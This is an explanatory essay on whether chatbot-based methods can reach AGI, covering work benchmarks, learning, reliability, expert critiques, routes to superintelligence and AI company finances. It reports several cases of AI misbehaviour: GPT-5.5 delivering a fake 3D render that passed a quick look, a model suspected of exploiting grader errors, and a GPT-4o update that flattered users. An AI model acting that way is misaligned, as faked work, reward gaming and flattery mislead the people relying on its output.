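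AI agents score much lower on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. It uses real freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the finished work. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8%, according to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025). The best result has since risen, and the Center titled a later update *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the increase may come from better harnesses, since the Center now runs each model in the strongest one available for its family.

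GDPval and the index produced such different results in 2025 because their tasks were different. A GDPval task comes with its brief, data and formatting rules, and the result is usually a document. A freelance project in the index may need several kinds of software, and the client has to accept all of it. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect rising scores to go with rising usefulness, but they consider even these tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

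Newer tests mostly use harder tasks. Researchers at UC Berkeley built Agents' Last Exam from assignments by working professionals to check predictions that agents would surpass people at almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. In July 2026, agents completed about one in four of its tasks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.

The GDPx test covers 206 tasks in 11 specialised fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 12% when the test launched on 1 November, and that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% by 26 November. Kan and colleagues chose these fields because they expect the strongest models to matter most there, so most people would do badly on the test too. The scores count refusals as failures, and safety filters stop some models from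 attempting certain biology and cybersecurity tasks that they might otherwise have completed.

### Context that nobody wrote down

A system that starts work with only a prompt is at a disadvantage, however intelligent it is, because some of the knowledge a job requires is never written down. An accountant might know, for example, that one client panics at the word "audit" and that the figures from the Leeds office always arrive late. Nobody records these facts because everyone who needs them already knows them. GDPval's 2025 results showed that models did well when the prompt contained everything they needed, and less well in jobs that involve inferring what a client wants but hasn't said.

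Agents can now search somebody's files and email, which removes part of this handicap. The AA-Briefcase benchmark tests how well they do this on 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks, with the necessary facts scattered over thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

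Full marks is a strict standard, and the 3% would be easier to interpret if we knew how a competent consultant would score with the same files. But on 31 of the tasks no model met even half the requirements, and strict marking is unlikely to explain that. All of the information in AA-Briefcase is also written down somewhere, unlike the client's fear of audits.

Models have become better at working out what a vague request means, though not steadily. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard into a game console. He says it immediately understood what he wanted and wrote six playable games without any public instructions to follow. He finds the remaining gaps harder to describe than those of earlier models because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

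GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, seems to have regressed at understanding what users want. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles with "what did the user want me to do", and that he had thought "those days were behind us". This is one commentator's opinion, but he says most of the feedback he has seen is also negative, and Altman has conceded that OpenAI has work to do on making its new models pleasant to work with.

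### Slow and unclear feedback

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, which is easy to get for code. It's much harder to get for tasks such as designing a good test for an AI system or assessing a philosophical argument, where only an expert can judge the result or it takes a long time to become clear.

Mollick's article describes how he told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take up no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps about parks and water projects that towns were about to fund. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. This is impressive, and anyone can check that the agendas are real. But whether Fable chose the right idea depends on whether sales reps will pay for the newsletter, and it would take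 months of running the business to find out. A developer who wanted to train a model on such decisions would have to wait that long to score each one.

AI can stand in for human graders fairly well when the work is a document. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agrees with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. The Center still uses people to grade the Remote Labor Index, because an AI judge that can't use the software misses the same problems as the AI worker. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a fake render that looked right at first sight, and a judge could catch it only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry.

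Training makes even small errors in a grader more serious. A model trained against an automatic grader is rewarded for whatever the grader scores highly, even when the grader is wrong, so it can learn to exploit those errors. thezvi suspects something like this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. If he is right, automatic grading has extended training to less clear-cut work but has not yet taught models what a good result is.

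### Learning on the job

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman called it a significant step towards AGI but said it was missing "many things quite important". Milmo and Kerr reported in *‘It’s missing something’* that one of these was the ability to "continuously learn" after launch. Researchers call this continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after training has ended. People do it without trying. A new employee who needs everything explained in the first week is useful by the third month, though she couldn't put into words much of what she has learned.

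The notes that chatbots save about their users partly substitute for learning. Notes work well for rules and for facts, such as the name of the user's company. They work less well for skills, just as reading a manual is a poor way to learn to drive.

Epoch AI directly tested whether models learn from practice, using the board game Earthborne Rangers. Leading models did not improve over 30 plays and scored far below expert humans, according to a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI*. Most people would get better at a board game with that much practice. The test covered only one game, though, and stronger models have come out since.

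Over the same year, models improved greatly at another game, the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Even the best models struggled with it at first, but six months later the best ones won more than nine in ten runs at its basic difficulty, Mantell and Stewart report. That improvement came from newer models replacing older ones. For abilities that everybody wants, it may hardly matter to users whether a model learns by itself or its developer releases a better one. But it matters a great deal for knowledge specific to one workplace, because no future model will be trained on the habits of the Leeds office unless somebody records them and feeds them in.

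The gap has narrowed for facts, which chatbots can now carry from one session to the next, but the little direct evidence on skills shows no similar narrowing. Hendrycks and colleagues' suspicion of such memory workarounds therefore seems justified for jobs that depend on experience as well as information.

### Errors that pile up

If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result, its chance of success is about 37% over 100 independent steps and about 0.004% over 1,000. Under these assumptions, a system would have to be almost perfect to have a realistic chance of completing a long project.

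People aren't almost perfect either, and they finish long projects because they notice mistakes and go back. If e is the chance of an error at each step, f the share of errors that the agent fixes in time, and n the number of steps, the calculation becomes:

Chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − f))ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, this gives:

| Errors the agent fixes | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
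|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |

An agent that fixes nine in ten of its errors can take on tasks ten times as long as one that fixes none, with the same chance of success, even if it is no better at the individual steps. This assumes that the steps are independent, which they aren't in real tasks. An agent that misunderstands the assignment at the start may do the next 99 steps correctly and still fail. Some errors also can't be fixed, such as sending the wrong email.

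Success therefore depends on whether the agent can see that something has gone wrong. This is easy with code, because a faulty program crashes or fails its tests. An Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 build an operating system from an empty folder. It coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days, writing, testing and reviewing code, and the result starts up on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The account comes from Anthropic, which sells Fable, but a project of that size could hardly have worked if errors had accumulated. In Epoch's pilot experiment, no program crashed to alert GPT-6 Astra to its mistake. The model had evidence of the mistake, in the form of hundreds of possible clues or just a few, but interpreted it as a discovery.

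On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether agents can do ordinary computer work, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% with partial credit but fully completed only 20.6% of tasks (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). Performance fell sharply as tasks grew longer. Agents had most trouble keeping track of many items, resolving contradictions and adapting when the requirements changed. The drop on longer tasks is consistent with compounding errors, though longer tasks may also be harder in other ways. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects rapid improvement because the best scores on the first OSWorld rose from about 30% in July 2025 to about 75% a year later.

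Reliability remains a problem even in short tasks. OpenAI reports that on a test with real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five of its attempts, which means it got more than a third of them wrong at least once. Benchmarks can also understate how much a mistake matters. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that very few of the tasks behind METR's well-known measurements punish a single error, while a surgeon or a negotiator may get no second attempt. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's internal data, that the tasks agents can manage in real work are much shorter than such measurements suggest.

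### Perceiving and handling objects

Most definitions of AGI exclude physical labour, but many mental tasks involve judging physical things, such as whether a shelf will hold or where a machine is likely to jam. Models learn mainly from text and images, which don't capture weight and friction directly.

This weakness has shrunk quickly by one measure. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. It also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots, and Anthropic says the improvement extends to tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. The figures are Anthropic's, and a simulation contains only the physics programmed into it, so it may leave out difficulties a robot would meet in a real kitchen, such as wet glasses and tangled cables.

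## Whether the methods behind chatbots can reach the goal

More training may fix some weaknesses of current systems, but others may come from how developers build them. Disputes about this are often confused because the claim "language models can't reach AGI" has two meanings. It can mean that a pure text predictor will never reach AGI, however large it is, or that no system built around a text predictor will, whatever developers add to it.

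Hardly anyone still disputes that larger language models alone will not bring AI to the human level. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and then Meta's chief AI scientist, said so in early 2025, as Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030* lists Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis among those who broadly share this view, and Genewein and colleagues broadly agree too. But no large developer still sells a pure text predictor. Today's chatbots also depend on tools and later training stages. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year those stages have started to match or overtake pretraining in the computing they use. We can therefore conclude little about Claude Fable 5.2 from an argument that GPT-3 could never have grown into AGI.

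The broader claim is much more contested. In a 2025 safety paper, researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that "under the current paradigm (broadly interpreted), we do not see any fundamental blockers" that would hold AI at the human level. If "broadly interpreted" means that every addition counts as part of the same paradigm, the claim can't turn out to be false. Genewein and colleagues make a more useful distinction. They count adding longer memory or lasting learning to today's kind of model as an evolution of the current method, and they expect AGI to need some of these additions. They would count a completely new architecture or training procedure as a replacement.

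### The case for extending what works

People who think current methods will suffice usually start from the claim that predicting text well requires modelling what the text describes. For example, a model given the first 40 moves of a chess game can't rely on memorised openings to predict the 41st. To give high probabilities to legal moves, it has to keep track of where the pieces are. Similarly, predicting the last page of a detective story well requires following the clues.

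Genewein and colleagues offer a mathematical version of this argument. An ideal predictor would consider every program that could have produced its data and give more weight to shorter ones. Combined with a planner that uses its predictions to choose actions, it would form the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. On this view, pretraining is a rough approximation of the ideal predictor that real computers can run. But no computer can run the ideal version, and the theory doesn't show how close a real network gets with limited computing power. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. A network can also find shortcuts. If few documents contain long multiplications, a model can predict most text well without learning to multiply.

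The next premise is that error falls predictably with scale. Researchers have found that the loss, the measure of prediction error that pretraining lowers, approximately follows a power law:

L = E + k × C^(−α)

C is the computing used for training. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict every word a person will write. Researchers estimate the constants k and α from experiments. The table uses an E of 1.69 and an α of 0.15, close to the values implied by a 2022 DeepMind study by Hoffmann and colleagues. The last column converts the loss back into a typical probability for the right token.

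| Training compute | Avoidable loss | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.25 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 100 times as much | 0.125 | 1.82 | 16.3% |
| 10,000 times as much | 0.06 | 1.75 | 17.3% |

Each hundredfold increase in effective compute halves the avoidable part of the loss. Effective compute counts better chips and better algorithms as well as more spending, and it has grown very fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying growth of 1.5 times in computing per dollar, 2.5 times in investment and 3 times in the efficiency of algorithms. They round the result, 11.25, down to 10. At that rate, the avoidable part of the loss would halve every two years.

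The law predicts loss, though, rather than the abilities people want from AI. A rise from 14.4% to 16.3% could mean that a model can now do a lawyer's job or that it places commas slightly better, and the formula can't be used to tell which. Developers may also run out of text later this decade. They could have models generate new training material, but models trained carelessly on their own output tend to get worse. A better way is to use extra computing to improve the answers first, then train the next model on the improved ones. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, reached superhuman play in roughly this way by learning from its own games.

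The last premise is that developers have overcome past weaknesses by adding a training stage or a tool. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought models already had abilities they couldn't use in a chat window, and that three changes would turn a chatbot into an "agent-coworker". Developers would have to teach it what a new employee learns about the company, let it think about a problem for much longer, and let it use a computer. He expected that by about 2027 companies could add such an agent as a remote worker with little setup.

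Three months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, OpenAI announced o1, a model that thinks for longer before answering, and by the autumn of 2026 all the big products included an agent that could use a computer. He was right about both. Giving agents the knowledge a new employee picks up about a company has proved harder. They still miss details scattered across the company's files, and they can't look up what nobody wrote down.

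Supporters of scaling have also been wrong about how to scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI estimated the first well-known scaling laws for language models and advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on over four times as much text. Chinchilla performed better with about the same amount of computing. Error did fall predictably with scale, but developers had spent two years building models that were too large for their data.

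This record makes it reasonable to expect further progress from extending current methods, particularly where a program can check the result. It is weaker evidence that the remaining problems can be solved, because developers fixed the easier ones first. A good test would be the board game Earthborne Rangers, which leading models played 30 times without improving. If developers work on lasting learning for several more years and their models still can't improve with practice, the case for extending current methods will look much weaker.

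### Learning about the world from text

LeCun thinks that text is the wrong material to start from. In a November 2026 interview, reported by 杨 (2026) in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he compared a language model with a small child. He said that a typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and that 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. The child has therefore taken in at least as much data as the model through sight alone. LeCun said in February that people upload that much video to YouTube in about 30 minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

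The arithmetic is correct, but a byte of vision carries less information than a byte of text, because most of what the eyes send at any moment repeats what they sent a moment earlier. People who are blind from birth miss nearly all of the 115 terabytes and still develop human intelligence, though they do touch things and move around. So the comparison supports a weaker conclusion, that text leaves out a great deal about the physical world. Developers now train chatbots on images and video as well, so a limit on training with text alone applies only to models that learn purely from text.

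LeCun also argued in February that "agentic systems cannot exist without predicting consequences of actions, and LLMs cannot do this." He wants to build world models, which predict how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action. A robot about to push a glass across a table, for example, would use its world model to predict whether the glass would slide or tip over.

LeCun thinks such a model should predict a simplified description of the future rather than generate the future in full detail, the way a chatbot generates text. Generating every detail works for language because a chatbot chooses from a limited set of tokens. In a video of a tree on a windy day, a generator would have to predict the position of every leaf, which is impossible and useless. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), can predict the tree's position and leave out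 its leaves.

In 2022 LeCun proposed a complete design with six modules: perception, a world model, a cost module that rates outcomes, a short-term memory, an actor that chooses actions, and a configurator that adjusts the rest to the task. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the design has no lasting store of facts. Facts go either in the world model's parameters, where changing them requires retraining, or in the short-term memory, which loses them when it is cleared. Chatbots without saved notes have a similar problem. The gap doesn't refute LeCun, because he was proposing a way to learn, but like chatbots, his design would need additions before it could do an office job.

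The two approaches may also be closer than the argument suggests. *From Tokens to States* (2026) describes language models as a restricted kind of world model and sets out a series of steps from predicting the next token to JEPA. The intermediate steps are models that predict several tokens at once, or predict the network's own next internal state. According to the paper, each step can start from the previous model, so developers are likely to get there gradually. But it calls the last step, to JEPA itself, a "true break", where training data becomes scarce and nobody knows the right architecture. Developers may be able to extend today's methods most of the way and then have to replace them.

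LeCun's record is mixed. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. About a year later, chatbots could correctly answer that the object moves. His claim that language models can't predict the consequences of actions is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 wrote and tested an operating system. But he was right that language models would be strongest where language supports reasoning, as in mathematics and code. He was also right when he said in February that no robot could yet do what a cat can do.

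If a model developed from today's chatbots could reliably control a robot in unfamiliar homes, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. Fable 5.2's improvement with a simulated robot is a small step in that direction. LeCun's alternative is still largely untested. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, has raised $1.03 billion but announced no date for its first world model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

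Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has a related doubt, which Genewein and colleagues call the "abstraction barrier". Current models learn concepts such as force and causality from people who had already worked them out. Genewein and colleagues think a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only what people knew before Newton, would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, AI could be superb at working with human concepts and still be poor at inventing new ones.

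No individual person could have made that leap either. It took people centuries of building instruments and running experiments. A fairer test, which Hassabis has suggested, would give an AI only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and ask it for general relativity. 一色 (2026) reports in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック* that Hassabis says today's systems would clearly fail. Success would be strong evidence against the barrier. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence, even if its ideas turn out to be new, because mathematicians can develop a concept without testing it against the physical world.

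### Learning quickly and learning from experience

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has a different objection. He thinks a high score on a familiar kind of task proves little, because developers can produce skill by training a system on enough data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two programs reached the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, a test of skill would rate them equally, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

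Results on Chollet's first set of puzzles show how much the distinction between a predictor and a system matters. He was right that larger text predictors wouldn't solve the puzzles, but a system built around one solved most of them. GPT-3 solved none in 2020, and GPT-4o, the product of a far larger effort, solved about 5% in 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing power. Chollet called this an important advance in adapting to new tasks, but said that o3 wasn't AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

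Chollet's point about efficiency still applies to training. LeCun notes that a person would need several thousand years to read the text used to train a language model. A developer could reply that a model is trained once for everybody, so the inefficiency hardly matters for common skills. It matters more for rare skills, where examples are scarce. A company with 40 past cases of an unusual kind of fraud can't produce millions more, and a new investigator has to learn from the few that exist. If models could learn unfamiliar games or jobs from as few examples as people need, little of Chollet's objection would remain.

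Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which exploit growing computing power, such as search and learning, eventually beat methods into which researchers build their own knowledge. Many people cite this in favour of larger language models. Sutton has since become a critic of that approach, objecting that such models depend on an enormous stock of human knowledge, which is what he warned against. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver argued that AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions and keep learning for as long as it runs.

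His case rests on a real difference between watching and acting. Suppose an engineer opened the left valve ten times, each time because he heard it hissing, but his log records only that he opened it. A model that learned from the log might open the left valve when the right one is leaking, then treat its own choice as evidence that the left one had been hissing. Genewein and colleagues list this "self-delusion" among the problems that could require major changes, since more logs wouldn't supply the missing information. A model that tries both valves and gets feedback on the results can correct itself.

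AlphaZero is the best evidence for Sutton's view, because it became superhuman without studying human games. Developers have also moved closer to his view by putting more of their computing into reinforcement learning. But so far the successful general systems have started from human text. Even DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had no human examples of reasoning, was built on a model pretrained on human writing. Nobody has produced a comparable general system that learned only from its own experience, though one that overtook the chatbots would prove Sutton right. If training on text followed by reinforcement learning keeps working in more and more fields, human knowledge will look like a good starting point.

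Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is less hostile to language models but critical of how they learn from experience. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he complained that reinforcement learning rewards or penalises a whole attempt according to its final result. If a model writes 10,000 tokens and gets the right answer, training makes all of them more likely, including any mistaken steps. A right-or-wrong mark contains at most one bit of information, whereas pretraining provides something to learn from at every token. People do better because they can review an attempt and work out which parts helped.

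Karpathy thought then that AGI was about a decade away, mainly because agents still couldn't retain what they learned or use computers well enough, problems he considered difficult but solvable. He also said that coding agents had been of little use for an unusual program he was writing. But in January 2026 he wrote that the share of his coding done by agents had risen from about 20% in November to about 80% in December. Agents have improved much less at retaining what they learn, so that part of his argument has held up better than his assessment of coding agents.

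### From usually right to reliably right

Gary Marcus thinks that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data, and that this makes them unreliable in ways that more data won't fix. He has long wanted to combine them with symbolic AI, programs that apply explicit rules to explicit facts. A calculator, for example, multiplies numbers it has never processed before as reliably as any others because it follows a procedure that works for all numbers, whereas a neural network may do well only on numbers like those in its training data.

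In March 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The title was wrong as a forecast of what AI would be able to do. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and AI has since gone from failing at school arithmetic to proving theorems that specialists couldn't. His more specific complaint was more accurate, since even GPT-6.2 Astra can't answer the same questions correctly every time.

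Marcus's proposed remedy has more support than his critics tend to admit. When a chatbot runs code to add up a budget, a symbolic program does the adding. Nobody could trust Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis until it had been checked with Lean, a strict rule-following checker. These examples support combining language models with symbolic programs, but they count against the idea that developers must build the rules into the model itself, since Lean was separate from the language model that wrote the proof. If a model without such tools were as reliable as a careful professional at long and unfamiliar tasks, the rest of Marcus's argument would be wrong.

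Karpathy takes a more practical view of reliability, which he formed while leading Tesla's work on self-driving cars. He says that each additional "nine" takes about the same amount of work, so going from 90% to 99% takes as long as reaching 90% did, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes as long again. A system can therefore be good enough to demonstrate while still several nines short of a safe product. This would explain how a system can amaze people for years without replacing anyone, even if nothing in principle prevents it from becoming reliable enough.

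If Karpathy is right, reliability should improve steadily but take a long time, and come first in work where mistakes do little harm. If Marcus is right, it should stop improving at some level, however much developers train their models, unless they add symbolic parts. Current evidence doesn't settle which is right, because the tasks in most tests get harder as the models improve. Researchers could find out by keeping a set of ordinary tasks fixed for several years and counting how often each new model gets all of them right.

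### A survey of AI researchers

People who doubt that current methods will suffice often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of those who answered, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The results appeared in March 2025 in a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025).

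The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. But respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning (about 260 people), and 31% chose AI with a physical body (about 150). The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people. If as many people answered the AGI questions as the reasoning questions, the 76% would be about 200 people.

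The sample probably leans towards doubt as well. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told AFP that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies that use them. That also means the companies' staff lean towards optimism, and Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt added that the companies' big investments "have to pay off".

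The wording matters even more, because the question was only about scaling up current AI approaches, though it covered all of them and not just language models. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI from a language model with better memory and lasting learning. Hassabis holds roughly this position. He thinks AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", and his examples include continual learning and better memory, according to Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. The survey is good evidence that many researchers rejected the idea that scaling alone would lead to AGI, and the leaders of the main developers reject it too.

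The answers also reflect when the panel worked, between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that AI systems had trouble with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked a structured memory of past events. AI systems have since become a good deal better at planning, but their ability to retain what they learn has improved much less.

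The survey also asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, which is easier to check against later events. Of the respondents, 61.8% said at least half. In the mathematics of 2026, language models find proofs largely with their own reasoning, so that share looks too high for finding a proof. It looks more reasonable if it also covers checking the proof. Respondents may have had either in mind, and many probably disagreed about what the question meant as much as about the answer, which is a reason for caution about the 76% too.

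### If the laboratories change methods

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think the dispute matters less than it seems. They call chatbots a pit stop, and think it makes little difference to the final outcome whether current methods can reach the goal. Developers can move their researchers, data centres and money to a new method as soon as one works. On this view, proof that language models are a dead end would affect how long the companies take, but they would still pursue the same goal.

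Developers have copied successful methods quickly. DeepSeek released its reasoning model four months after OpenAI announced o1, although OpenAI had kept much of its method secret. Within two years every major chatbot had a reasoning mode. Yudkowsky has been wrong, however, about how soon developers would need a new method. In 2023 he said that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected this technology to become. That mistake does not undermine his argument, which depends on whether developers can switch methods rather than on when they will have to.

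Genewein and colleagues expand on this view by describing four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Developers can follow these routes at the same time, and progress on one can speed up the others.

| Route | How it would work | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| More scale | Larger models, more data and more computing | Shortages of good data, money or energy, and diminishing returns |
| New methods | A different architecture or way of training | Researchers may not find one, and can hardly predict when they will |
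| Many agents | Large numbers of AGI systems working together like a company or a market | Coordination costs, and errors or manipulation that spread between agents |
| Recursive improvement | AI systems help to build better AI systems | A lack of reliable ways to judge the results, and slow experiments |

All four routes start from AGI, so the table can't show that today's chatbots will reach it, only why AI might not stop at the human level once it gets there. Suppose a developer could run 1,000 copies of an AGI and the models then stopped improving. If effective compute still grew tenfold a year, the developer could run 100 million copies after five years. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to believe that such a workforce would fall short of superintelligence, even if no copy was smarter than a person.

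Genewein returned to these numbers in an essay that IT之家's *成本狂降至 100 万分之一* dates to 19 November 2026. He estimates that the number of available agents could grow more than a thousandfold by 2030, even with physical and economic limits. But he warns that scaling alone doesn't guarantee every ability that superintelligence requires, according to *Что будет после AGI* (2026). Extra copies of one model don't always help, because they are likely to share its mistakes, and even a hundred million agents won't correct an error in judgment that they all make. Human research fields work partly because their members have different training and disagree.

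Genewein and colleagues say, with low confidence, that the two most likely outcomes are that progress stalls before AGI or that AGI develops fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence. They think AI would stop exactly at the human level only if several of the obstacles turned out to be impossible to overcome. The choice of method matters because progress could stall. If the current method fails, developers have to find another before their investors lose patience. AI research lost much of its funding after disappointments in the 1970s and again around 1990.

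The method also affects how well anyone can predict progress. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling the only one of the four routes with past data to which forecasters can fit a model. They call the effects of a true change of method nearly impossible to predict. Which method succeeds may not matter to someone asking only whether AI will ever outperform people at any mental task, but it does matter to someone deciding what to study next year.

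The view that developers will switch methods can become impossible to refute, because every failure of the current method can be taken to mean that the right one hasn't arrived yet. The view would be weaker if the large developers failed to adopt a clearly better method. LeCun left Meta after disagreeing with its direction, so his company may eventually provide a test, but his method hasn't yet been shown to work better. The view would also be weaker if the right method needed something that money can't speed up. If AI has to learn new concepts from the physical world, as Lerchner suspects, it will have to wait for experiments that extra chips can't speed up, such as chemical reactions.

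## Whether chatbots speed up the building of their successors

A chatbot that never becomes AGI could still help produce it by earning money to fund the next system, supplying data to train that system, or doing some of the research. This would be true even if LeCun or Sutton is right that AGI needs a different method.

### Money

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic added third-quarter results to its prospectus. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

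OpenAI publishes no accounts. Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), from unnamed sources, that the company was close to that figure in late September. Four times Anthropic's third quarter is about $68 billion, so the two are probably of similar size. They got there at different speeds. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

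The largest technology firms spend far more than either company earns. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, most of it on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Some of these figures are more reliable than others, because US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited ones for part of a year.

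| Figure | Amount | Has an auditor checked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | It should have, under the prospectus rules |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Probably not |
| OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | No, this is a press report |
| Capital spending of the four firms, 2025 | $410 billion | Auditors check each firm's annual accounts, but not this total |
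| Capital spending of the four firms, 2026 | About $725 billion | No, this is a plan |

There is strong evidence that chatbot revenue pays for research at Anthropic. The company's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, so customers covered about 97% of its operating costs, including research. (Its net loss was $23.29 billion, but net losses this year come mostly from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar items, not from spending.) The share of costs that customers cover varies, however. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter. Revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third, after more than doubling from the first to the second.

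Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. To meet these commitments, either sales must keep growing very fast or investors must make up the difference, which they have been willing to do so far. Anthropic's share sale in November raised more than twice what customers had paid it in the first nine months of the year. However, existing shareholders were also due to sell, and the company gets nothing from their shares, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Chatbots therefore help fund the next model partly through the revenue they bring in and partly because investors expect that revenue to grow substantially.

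### Data

People who use a chatbot also produce training data. A user may press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or rephrase a question because the answer didn't address what they meant. In coding, the software can record whether the program passed its tests and whether the programmer kept the change. A developer can train a reward model on these signals, much as OpenAI did with its contractors' rankings, or turn real requests into practice tasks for the next model.

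InstructGPT is an early example, because most of the prompts Ouyang and colleagues used came from customers trying an earlier version of the model. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users now rated a single answer, OpenAI would get 1.2 million ratings a week, about 36 times the number of prompts for which contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT.

More ratings don't necessarily make a better model. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal for an update of GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users' ratings, like those of InstructGPT's contractors, reflect what people like, which may not be what is correct.

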